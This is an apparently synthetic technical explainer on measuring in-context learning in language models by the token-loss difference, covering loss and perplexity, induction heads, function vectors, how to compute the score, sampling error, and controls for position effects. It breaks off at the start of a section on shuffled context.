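# Measuring in-context learning by the fall in loss across the context

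## Two meanings of in-context learning and the terms needed

A language model usually predicts later parts of a text better than earlier parts because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers use the size of this improvement to measure in-context learning, a trained model's ability to adapt to the text it is given without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

The opening of the first Harry Potter novel shows the effect on a small scale. It mentions "Mr and Mrs Dursley", then "Mr Dursley", then "Mrs Dursley". A model that had not been trained on the book would be unlikely to predict "Dursley" the first time, because thousands of other surnames would fit. By the third mention, it could use the previous two, and the name would be easy to predict. A model that had memorized the book would predict the name correctly the first time, so it would show almost no improvement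 on that name. To measure the effect, researchers run a model over many texts and take the difference between its prediction error at an early point and at a late point. The best-known version, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), compares the 50th unit of text with the 500th.

### Tokens, loss and position

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". At every point in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

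The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave it:

loss = −ln p

Loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose for simplicity that "Dursley" is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2,000 at the first mention and 4 in 5 at the third. The loss then falls from 7.6 nats to 0.22. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token.

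The probability is e raised to minus the loss, so a loss of 3 nats means a probability of about 0.05, or 1 in 20. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 20, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty.

Averaging the loss over tokens amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one very low probability can raise the mean loss a lot. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.005, the losses are 0.69 and 5.30 nats and their mean is 3.0, for a perplexity of 20. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.05, while their plain average is about 0.25. A difference between two mean losses corresponds to a ratio of geometric mean probabilities, so a fall of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

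The context is the text available to the model when it makes a prediction, up to some maximum length. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and Olsson and colleagues' models could take 8,192. A token's position is how many tokens into the context it is. The loss at position 500 of a single text is not very informative, because the 500th token may be a comma or a rare chemical name. Researchers therefore average the loss at each position over many texts. The loss curve is this mean loss plotted against position. The training curve is loss plotted against training time, although papers often call both graphs loss curves.

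### Few-shot learning and falling loss

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, made the phrase "in-context learning" widely known. Brown and colleagues put worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, then added one more English word and let the model continue. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into a context of 2,048 tokens, and they never updated the weights. This is few-shot learning, and the natural way to score it is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers the new query correctly. In one test, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose more steeply for larger models. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model in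 this setting learns a task from scratch or recognises one from its training.

The other meaning goes back to a paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which came out in the same year and from the same company as the GPT-3 paper. They measured the loss at each position in ordinary text, without setting the model any tasks. For a model of a given size, the loss falls roughly as a power law, which means that each doubling of the position cuts it by about the same proportion. They also compared transformers, the design behind GPT-3, with LSTMs, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has processed into a summary of fixed size. The LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones. An average over the whole context would have shown that the transformers were better, but not that their advantage was on the later tokens.

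Olsson and colleagues described few-shot learning as the micro view of in-context learning and falling loss as the macro view. They chose falling loss for their own work because it is more general. Loss at later positions reflects any use of the context that helps with prediction, including uses nobody has thought to test, whereas few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the researcher picks. They acknowledged that falling loss "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest".

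That is a serious drawback if one wants to know what a model can do. The loss at late positions would fall if a model got better at tracking names, followed the author's style more steadily or learned to pick up unfamiliar codes, and the average doesn't show which of these has changed. The average also weights each behaviour by how much it affects the loss on the tokens in the sample. Names recur often in ordinary prose, while lists of ten worked examples followed by a query are rare, so a model could become much better at few-shot tasks and barely move the average. Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about the training curve, on which the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic. They did expect the two views to agree on the whole, and wrote that general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks.

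They called their number the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed the name "token-loss difference" because the old name could lead readers to mistake the score for a measure of few-shot learning. They also reversed the subtraction, so a positive number means better prediction later in the context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a version of the measure with the same sign convention.

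Some researchers widen the term instead of choosing between the two meanings. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) applies it to any use of earlier observations to support later predictions, provided that the model acquired the ability by training on many different sequences. The spectrum runs from simple memory, such as repeating a piece of information after a delay, through resolving linguistic dependencies to few-shot learning and beyond. By this definition, predicting "Dursley" correctly at the third mention is in-context learning, near the simple end of the spectrum.

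### Induction heads and function vector heads

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each position in the context it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads. At a given position, a head spreads a fixed total of attention weight over the current token and the earlier ones, collects information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so a model can use earlier tokens only through them. The twelve models in Yin and Steinhardt's study, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, have between 48 and 1,200 heads each.

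An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the context and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. With "Mrs" as A and "Dursley" as B, this explains why the third mention is easy to predict.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" attends at every position to the token just before and copies information about it into the current position's vector. The vector at "Dursley" then contains information about the "Mrs" that preceded it. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, gives most of its weight to positions whose vectors contain that information, such as the one at "Dursley", and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token. A single head cannot do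 this because the weight it gives to an earlier position depends on the vectors at that position and the current one, and the vector at "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs" until another head has added it. Ordinary transformers with only one layer therefore have no induction heads.

The rule applies to any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. Further down the same page, "Mrs Potter" appears after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on "Potter" went up during the part of training when induction heads form.

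To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues tested attention heads on a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. They left out the most common and the rarest tokens. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition makes the next one predictable. The prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the token that followed the current one in an earlier copy. A separate copying score measures whether the head's output favours the token it attends to. By their definition, an induction head must do both. In practice the scores form a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

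Yin and Steinhardt use a simpler test that scores only attention. They give the model 50 random tokens twice and average the results over 1,000 such sequences. Leaving out copying could matter for a few heads. Olsson and colleagues found some in their larger models that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, meaning that they favour other tokens over the one they attend to. A test that scores only attention would count those heads as induction heads.

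Using this narrow definition, Olsson and colleagues argued from experiments on 34 models that induction heads might be responsible for most of the fall in loss across the context, even in large models.

Function vector heads are the rival candidates, at least for few-shot learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts made of example pairs, such as words with their opposites, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer showed a rule, and put back the recorded output of one head at a time. The function vector heads are those whose output did most to restore the probability of the correct answer, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding a vector built from just ten heads to a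 prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks and counting only queries the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector holds something closer to an instruction, such as "give the opposite", which later layers carry out. It cannot simply contain the answers, because the queries were new. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors from the similar "task vectors", which researchers take from the model's whole running state rather than from selected heads.

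Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of their twelve models no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%.

### Task recognition and task learning

Even when a prompt contains worked examples, a model can reach a correct answer in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task recognition and task learning.

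In task recognition, the model uses the context to identify a task it already knows. Pan and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The reviews and labels show that the task is to judge sentiment, so the model can apply what it learned about sentiment in training. It may do well even if some labels are wrong, such as a glowing review marked "negative". Pan and colleagues define pure task recognition as the case where the model's prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels in the examples, but not on which label belongs to which input.

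Task learning depends on how inputs are paired with outputs, because the model has to acquire a mapping that it did not already have. To require this, Pan and colleagues replace "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, and assign them at random for every prompt. The model therefore cannot have learned in training which symbol means "positive" in a particular prompt.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the model's answer shows the difference between task recognition, which the paper calls task retrieval, and task learning. The prompt uses an invented operation, written a(?)b, and the worked examples follow the rule a + b + 1. Asked for 51(?)36, a model that falls back on ordinary addition answers 87, while one that has picked up the rule from the examples answers 88. One may still object that adding one to a sum is hardly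 new to a model trained on a lot of arithmetic, and Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. The distinction has held up well enough that *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for each in separate attention heads.

Both definitions assume a prompt made of examples, but the token-loss difference is measured on ordinary text, where they apply less neatly. Fifty tokens into a document, a model may have identified the text as a French tenancy agreement, which is recognition of a source if not of a task. A table of product codes further on may require it to learn a mapping that exists nowhere else. The recurring name is harder to classify. The pairing of "Mrs" with "Dursley" is new to the model, but it already has the rule for repeating the pair. Olsson and colleagues count the repetition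 of arbitrary sequences as a simple form of few-shot learning, while a stricter reader would call it copying. All of these lower the loss at later positions and are included in the same average. This leaves open how much of the fall each accounts for, and whether any of it shows that a model has learned a new mapping rather than merely used its context.

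## How to compute the loss curve and the token-loss difference

The token-loss difference is easy to compute, but the score depends on the texts, the tokenizer and the exact positions. Papers differ on all three, and on which loss they subtract from which.

### The procedure

1. Choose a corpus that played no part in the model's training.
2. Choose a context length C, keep only documents with at least C + 1 tokens, and cut each one off after C + 1.
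3. Give the model one document at a time, with nothing else in the context.
4. Record the loss on every token after the first.
5. Average the losses at each position over all the documents. The result is the loss curve.
6. Subtract the mean loss at position 500 from the mean loss at position 50.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the protocol in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 10,000 long documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with contexts of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

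Write ℓ(d, j) for the loss at position j of document d, and D for the number of documents. The loss curve is then

L(j) = [ℓ(1, j) + ℓ(2, j) + … + ℓ(D, j)] / D

and the score is

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

If the mean loss is 3.2 nats at position 50 and 2.8 at position 500, the token-loss difference is 0.4 nats.

The corpus should be new to the model because the loss has less room to fall on memorised text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the score on validation data, which is text set aside before training.

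The length requirement keeps the same documents in the average at every position. Suppose half the documents are 200-token recipes with a mean loss of 2.5 nats throughout, and the other half are long reports with a mean loss of 3.0 throughout. Without the requirement, the curve would rise from 2.75 nats at position 50 to 3.0 at position 500 because the recipes drop out, even though the loss on each kind of text is flat. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a comparison of 80 models on recent text, averages over whichever documents reach a given point, so a changing mix of documents can change the shape of its curves in this way. With the requirement, however, the score describes only long documents.

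Step 3 rules out packing several unrelated documents into one context, which is common in training, because the token at position 500 might then have only 30 tokens of its own document before it.

A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a single pass, so a document of 513 tokens yields 512 losses. Olsson and colleagues saved the loss on every token of 10,000 examples, each 512 tokens long. Saving all the losses takes little storage and lets the researcher compute every variant described below without running the model again.

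Counting conventions can shift the positions by one. Kapl and colleagues define position 50 as the token with 50 tokens before it, or the 51st token of the document. The shift hardly matters at position 50, where one more token of context typically lowers the loss by a few thousandths of a nat, but it matters more over the first few tokens, where the curve is steep.

### The sign

Olsson and colleagues use both sign conventions. They define the score as the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, so a good score is negative. When they report their results, they reverse the subtraction and give positive values of less than 0.15 nats early in training and about 0.4 nats later.

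Yin and Steinhardt, like Şahin and colleagues, subtract the late loss from the early one, and this report does the same. Other papers keep the original definition, which subtracts the early loss from the late one. For example, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe a drop in the score as the sign that their model has acquired in-context learning. A negative score therefore means that the model gets worse with more context only if the formula subtracts the late loss from the early one.

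### What a score of 0.4 nats means

The score converts into a ratio of typical (geometric mean) probabilities, position 500 over position 50:

e^(−L(500)) / e^(−L(50)) = e^(L(50) − L(500))

A score of 0.4 nats (about 0.58 bits) therefore means the typical probability of the right token is multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.49. In the example above, the probability rises from 4.1% to 6.1% and perplexity falls from 24.5 to 16.4. The factor is the same wherever the loss starts. For example, a fall from 2.0 nats to 1.6 raises the typical probability from 13.5% to 20.2%.

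The factor of 1.49 need not apply to any particular token. The score would also be 0.4 if the loss at position 500 were 4 nats lower for one token in ten and unchanged for the rest. Each token with the lower loss would be about 55 times as probable as before, which is quite possible for a surname that has already appeared twice.

### Why positions 50 and 500

Olsson and colleagues say they chose positions 50 and 500 "somewhat arbitrarily". Their examples were 512 tokens long, so position 500 is near the end. By position 50, the language and type of document are usually clear, so the score leaves out most of the steep early fall in loss that comes from working them out.

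They checked their choice of positions in two ways. For their larger models, which accept 8,192 tokens, they instead computed the difference between the loss at the last position and the loss at various earlier ones. The amount of in-context learning still varied only slightly from model to model. They also plotted how fast the loss fell across the context at each position, throughout training. Before the abrupt change early in training that coincides with the formation of induction heads, the loss largely stopped falling at around position 50. After the change, it kept falling well past that position. The jump in the score would therefore appear with many other pairs of positions.

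These checks support conclusions about when the score jumps and how models compare, but the size of the score still depends on the positions chosen. For example, if the loss falls by the same amount with each doubling of the position, a fall of 0.4 nats between positions 50 and 500 is about 0.12 nats per doubling, and the same model would score only 0.24 nats between positions 100 and 400. A score reported without its positions is therefore incomplete.

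The definitions would also disagree if the score started within the first few tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. A score that started at position 1 would include that gain, so larger models would show more in-context learning.

A score that stops at position 500 cannot show whether a model uses text thousands of tokens back. This mattered little when examples were 512 tokens long, but it matters a lot for models with long contexts.

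### Windows, bins and slopes

A single position gives a noisy estimate, because each document contributes only one token to each mean. Kapl and colleagues average over 21 neighbouring positions at each end instead:

token-loss difference = mean of L(40) to L(60) − mean of L(490) to L(510)

If the overall score is 0.4 and the loss falls by the same amount each time the position doubles, the loss falls by about 0.07 nats between positions 40 and 60. But the higher losses before position 50 nearly cancel the lower ones after it, so averaging over the window changes the early mean by only about 0.001 nats. Windows of this size therefore remove a lot of noise and introduce almost no bias.

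*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), a study of how well models predict human reading times, uses a wider late window, from 450 to 550. Its printed formula adds up the differences for all 21 × 101 = 2,121 pairs of positions in each text but divides by 200, so implementing it literally would give a score about 10.6 times too large. The version to use is the one the paper's text describes, an ordinary difference between two averages.

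The score can rise because early predictions got worse, whichever positions a researcher picks. Suppose model A's loss falls from 3.2 nats to 2.8 and model B's from 3.5 to 3.0. Model B has the higher score, 0.5 against 0.4, but predicts worse at both positions. Kapl and colleagues warn about this, and one of their models scored higher than the standard model while predicting worse at both ends of the context. They report the two window means as well as the difference, which is good practice.

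The two means don't show the shape of the curve between them, so Kapl and colleagues group the positions into bins whose upper ends are powers of two (1–2, 3–4, 5–8, 9–16 and so on). A context of 4,096 tokens gives 12 bins. Each bin after the first two covers twice as many positions as the one before, so the late bins, where the curve is flattest and small differences matter most, average over the most tokens. To see how the gain grows with context, they keep the early window at 40–60 and replace the late window with the bin that ends at 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. Taking a plain average of the bins as the model's overall loss would be a mistake, because it would give the first two positions as much weight as the last 2,048.

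The bins suit the way the loss falls. Moving from position 50 to 100 doubles the preceding text, while moving from 450 to 500 adds only 11%. Olsson and colleagues therefore measure the slope of the loss against the logarithm of position, which they describe as in-context learning per percentage increase in context length. A fall of 0.4 nats over a tenfold increase gives an average slope of 0.17, so 1% more context lowers the loss by about 0.0017 nats. Neighbouring positions give a poor estimate of the slope because the expected fall between them is too small. Between positions 500 and 501 it is about 0.0003 nats, far below the noise in either mean. Comparing successive bins is much more reliable because the context doubles from one to the next, giving an expected fall of 0.12 nats.

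*Forgetting Transformer* (2025), which introduces a modified form of attention, explains how to interpret the slope. It assumes that, given the same amount of preceding text, tokens at all positions are equally hard to predict on average. Predicting the 100th token from the 90 before it is then about as hard as predicting the 90th from everything before it. If the loss is lower at position 100 than at position 90, the model must be getting some help from the first ten tokens. The slope at a given position therefore reflects how much the model benefits from text about that many tokens back. Where the curve is flat, either the distant text doesn't help or the model cannot use it. The assumption holds for the data in that paper because each sequence starts at a random point. It may not hold if every sequence starts at the beginning of a document.

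### Corpus and tokenizer

A model gains more from its context when the text is repetitive, so the same model will score differently on source code, novels and encyclopedia articles. Şahin and colleagues counted how often a pair of adjacent tokens had occurred earlier in the same context. In their training data, taken from a large mixed collection called the Pile, repeated pairs accounted for 31.7% of tokens. They also show that the score develops differently during training when it is restricted to tokens that copying could not predict, and they conclude that its meaning depends on the text used to compute it. Yin and Steinhardt use 10,000 examples from the Pile, so a score of 0.4 in their set-up does not mean the same thing as a score of 0.4 on educational web pages.

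The tokenizer affects the score in two ways. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces longer tokens, so position 500 is further into the text. Each longer token also carries more of the text's uncertainty. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.1 nats per character between the early and late positions. The score is 0.4 nats if tokens average four characters and 0.5 nats if they average five, although the model predicts the text equally well. Kapl and colleagues study models with vocabularies of 49,152 or 128,256 tokens, depending on model size. They select separate documents for the two context lengths and compare each model only with a standard model of the same size.

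To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers have to define positions by the text. *Uncheatable Eval* uses bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. The paper divides the loss on each token equally among the token's bytes, then averages the losses at each byte position. For example, a four-byte token with a loss of 2.8 nats contributes 0.7 nats to each of its bytes. The paper converts this to bits and expresses it as a percentage of the eight bits in a byte, which is 12.6% in this example. The equal division is a convention, since the first letter of a word is usually much harder to guess than the last, but it keeps the total loss for each token the same.

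*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses stretches of characters instead. A reference model picks out tokens in government reports that it predicts well with the whole document available and much worse with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. These make up only 1.42% of all tokens, so a plain average over late positions would consist almost entirely of tokens that don't depend on distant text in this way. The method records where the selected tokens begin and end in the text, then finds the corresponding tokens for each model under test. A researcher could also use character positions to fix the early and late windows of the token-loss difference.

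### Sampling error

A different set of documents would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose the losses at a given position have a standard deviation of 3 nats, which is plausible when some tokens are nearly certain and others are rare names. With 10,000 documents, the standard error of each mean is 3/√10,000 = 0.03 nats. If the errors in the two means are independent, the standard error of their difference is

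√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042 nats

A fall of 0.4 nats is more than nine times the standard error of 0.042, so it is clearly real. Comparing models is harder. If two models score 0.40 and 0.45 on separate sets of 10,000 documents, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 0.042, or 0.06 nats. The gap of 0.05 is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to which documents each model received. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the gap would take about 230,000 documents per model.

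It takes less compute to run both models on the same documents and take the difference between their scores on each one. An odd word at position 500 raises both models' losses, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores across documents, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r). With r = 0.95, the standard error falls from 0.06 to 0.013. Wider windows also reduce it. If the losses on the tokens within a window were independent, averaging over 21 positions would divide the standard error by √21, or about 4.6.

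| Design, with 10,000 documents per model | Standard error of the gap (nats) | A 0.05-nat gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single positions, different documents | 0.060 | 0.8 |
| Single positions, same documents | 0.013 | 3.7 |
| Windows of 21 positions, different documents | 0.013 | 3.8 |
| Windows of 21 positions, same documents | 0.003 | 17 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because tokens in the same document are not independent. A passage of dense legal prose may be hard to predict throughout a window, so 21 tokens from it contain less information than 21 tokens from different documents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related observations, and for combining them with pairing. For the token-loss difference, a simple equivalent is to compute one score per document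 from its two window means, subtract one model's score from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of documents. This method requires no assumptions about how tokens within a document are related.

Olsson and colleagues used the same examples for every model and every stage of training, so their data allow paired comparisons. Measuring loss also avoids one source of noise that affects many other tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in the model's predictions. Loss on a fixed text avoids the second kind because it is computed from the model's probabilities without a random draw, whereas a model that writes out answers may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

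*Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out that one error bar per model is generally not enough to compare the models on a list. The standard error of a paired comparison differs from pair to pair because it depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. The paper recommends publishing the pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Kapl and colleagues trained each of their language models only once, so a gap between two models could be much larger than the sampling error and still be partly due to chance differences between runs.

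## How to check that context, not text position, lowers the loss

The token-loss difference compares predictions of different tokens. The 500th token of a document has more text before it than the 50th, but it also comes from a different part of the document, which may be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the context. Averaging over 10,000 documents evens out the variation between individual words, but not differences that most of the documents share. For example, source code files often open with a licence notice that a model can predict almost word for word, so the loss may rise when the code begins. Scientific papers often open with their authors' names, which are hard to guess, so the loss may fall after the first few lines even for a model that can use only the last ten tokens.

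Images are an extreme case of loss depending on position as well as context. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images and videos one token at a time. An image becomes a sequence of pixels, row by row from the top left, with separate tokens for the red, green and blue values. In videos, the mean loss per frame falls along the sequence much as it does in language. In images, however, the loss is highest on the first pixels but also high near the centre, where the model already has about half the picture as context. This is presumably because people put the subject in the middle of a photograph, and a face is harder to predict than sky. The pixels near the centre are harder to predict, so the high loss there doesn't mean that context has stopped helping.

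### Whether text gets harder as it goes on

Linguists studied the same question for text long before transformers existed. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, started from a result in information theory that the most efficient way to send information through a noisy channel is at a constant rate. They reasoned that if people write efficiently, each word should on average be equally hard to guess for someone who knows everything before it. Entropy, the mean loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, measures this difficulty.

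In 2002 no model could make good use of a whole document, so Genzel and Charniak could not measure this entropy directly. They split it into two parts instead:

entropy given everything before = entropy given the current sentence so far − information from earlier sentences

As a document goes on, more sentences precede the next word, so they should give more information about it. If the left side is constant, the first term on the right must grow too. A model that ignores earlier sentences should therefore have a higher loss on later sentences.

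Genzel and Charniak found this in newspaper articles, using three estimates of how hard each sentence is to predict. One used an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, and another used a statistical parser. The third was based on the longest run of words at the start of each sentence that also occurred in a training corpus. All three estimates rose with the sentence number, except that the third dipped at the second sentence. Genzel and Charniak traced part of that dip to a stock phrase, "the terms were not disclosed", which opened 1.5% of second sentences. Prepositions and determiners also became harder to predict, so rarer nouns in later sentences can't fully explain the rise.

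A constant rate requires the first term to rise, but a rise doesn't prove that the rate is constant, because the information from earlier sentences could grow faster or more slowly than that term. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, estimated the left side directly with GPT-2, a transformer that can condition on the whole article. They measured the mean loss at each word position over roughly the first 500 words of articles from the *New York Times*, a web collection of news and an Arabic newspaper. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, again had a higher loss on later text in all three collections.

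GPT-2's loss fell sharply at the start of the articles in every collection. It then kept falling ever more slowly in the *New York Times*, rose again and levelled off in the web news, and rose slowly before falling in the Arabic articles. Verma and colleagues concluded there was no clear evidence for a constant rate. But GPT-2 is an imperfect predictor, so its loss could fall even if the entropy did not.

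Two of their side experiments matter more for anyone computing a token-loss difference. Putting the headline before the article greatly lowered the loss on the opening words but made hardly any difference after 100 words. Keeping headlines therefore lowers the loss at position 50 but not at position 500, which reduces the score. They also compared GPT-2 before and after extra training on articles from the same source. The extra training helped most at the beginnings of articles, probably because the original model had to infer the kind of text from the context. Some of the early fall in loss therefore comes from recognizing the source.

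The trigram results suggest that, at least in news, the score understates how much context helps, because the later words are harder to begin with. However, Verma and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training data with a single placeholder. They noted that rare words are common at the beginnings of articles, so the placeholder may have made those beginnings easier for the trigram model to predict than the original text. The trigram model also uses only two words of context, far fewer than 50, so it is better to measure the effect of position with the model and texts one is using.

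### Holding the token fixed

The remedy is to predict the same token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last k tokens:

1. Choose the target tokens, such as those at positions 490 to 510 in each document.
2. Run the model on the whole document and record the loss on each target.
3. Run the model on only the k tokens before each target and record the loss on the same target.
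4. Subtract the full-context loss from the short-context loss for each target, then average over targets and documents.
5. Repeat with other values of k, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400.

The result is the amount by which text more than k tokens back lowers the loss. The target is the same in both runs, so it no longer matters whether tokens around position 500 are easy or hard to predict.

With k = 50, the token-loss difference splits exactly into two parts. Count positions so that the token at position 50 has 50 tokens before it, and write L₅₀(500) for the mean loss on the token at position 500 when the model gets only the 50 tokens before it. Then

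L(50) − L(500) = [L(50) − L₅₀(500)] + [L₅₀(500) − L(500)]

The first bracket measures the effect of position, because it compares different tokens with the same amount of context. The second measures how much the extra 450 tokens of context lower the loss on the same token. Suppose L(50) is 3.2 nats and L(500) is 2.8, for a score of 0.4. If L₅₀(500) is 3.3, the extra context lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, and later tokens are 0.1 nats harder to predict. If L₅₀(500) is 3.0, the extra context lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, and the other half of the score comes from later tokens being easier to predict. *Forgetting Transformer* assumes that tokens at all positions are equally hard to predict given the same amount of preceding text, which is equivalent to setting the first bracket to zero.

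The full-context losses need only one run per document, but step 3 needs a separate run for every target at each value of k. With 21 targets in each of 10,000 documents and five values of k, that is just over a million short runs. Starting a single run per document at position 440 takes less compute and gives the 21 targets between 50 and 70 tokens of context. If each doubling of the context lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, this underestimates the benefit of the distant text by only about 0.03 nats.

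Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, used this method on LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. They varied the context from 5 to 1,000 tokens and compared the loss with the loss on the same words when the model got all the preceding text. Text more than about 150 tokens back improved perplexity by only 1% on newspaper articles, as did text more than about 250 tokens back on Wikipedia. The useful distance varied widely between words. Determiners such as "the" depended only on the last ten tokens, while infrequent words benefited from text more than 200 tokens back.

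Transformers can use more distant text, but most of their easy predictions don't need it. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model had predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, and looked for the shortest context that still let it do so. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on texts including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. In long documents, with contexts of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of these predictions.

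Despite this result, distant text may still affect the loss substantially. Vakilian and colleagues left out every token that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and those tokens account for most of the loss. Their test also ignores improved predictions of tokens that already pass it. If distant text raises the probability of the right token from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by about 0.4 nats, but the shorter context may still count as sufficient. When they required the short context to reproduce the model's probabilities over possible next tokens, they needed more of the text, especially under a strict standard.

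Researchers can also use the two losses to find the tokens that depend on distant text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* does this, as described in the previous section. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a similar measure, LongPPL, which adds a second condition. A reference model must predict the token better with the full context than with a local chunk, and its loss with the full context must not be high. LongPPL was unstable, with occasional enormous values, on documents with fewer than ten such tokens. Using a separate reference model to choose the tokens is sensible. If the model under test were used instead, some tokens would qualify only because its short-context prediction was bad by chance, and the benefit of context would look too large.

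### What goes wrong when the context is cut

Cutting the context removes information, but it can also start the text mid-sentence or even mid-word. A model trained mostly on whole documents will have seen few openings like this, and may need some of its 50 tokens of context to identify the kind of text. That raises the short-context loss and makes the distant text look more useful than it is. The effect should shrink as k grows, since the last few hundred tokens usually make the subject and style clear. It should also be smaller for models whose training texts often started at random points. A simple precaution is to move the cut to the nearest sentence boundary.

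The cut also changes the target's position in the context, for example from 500 to 50, which may matter for models that learn a separate vector for each position. Vakilian and colleagues avoid this by leaving the full text in place and masking attention to the part they want to exclude. The mask has to apply to every token in the short context, not just the target. Otherwise, information from the excluded text can reach the target in the next layer through the tokens in between.

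A sliding window, in which each token can attend only to the last k tokens, gives short-context losses for the whole document in one run, but it leaks earlier context. Each layer can carry information forward by up to k tokens, so text from well before the window can still reach the target. The window can also disrupt the model. Many transformers put a lot of attention weight on the first token of the context, whatever that token is, which makes it an "attention sink". Once that token leaves the window, the weight has to go elsewhere. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) reports trying sliding windows without much success, possibly for this reason. If the input itself is cut instead, the new first token can become the sink.

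The most thorough solution is to train a separate model for each kind of context. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) did this in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* with small transformers and Wikipedia text. They trained one model with 512 extra tokens of earlier text, one without them, and others with altered versions of those tokens. Each model was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so a higher loss meant that information was missing. The method took about 100 training runs, which rules it out for large models.

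### Shuffled and unrelated text

Cutting the distant text shows how much it helps, but not which of its properties help. To test that, one can alter the distant tokens while keeping their number the same. Shuffling the words destroys their order but keeps the vocabulary. Replacing them with a passage from another document removes everything specific to the original text.

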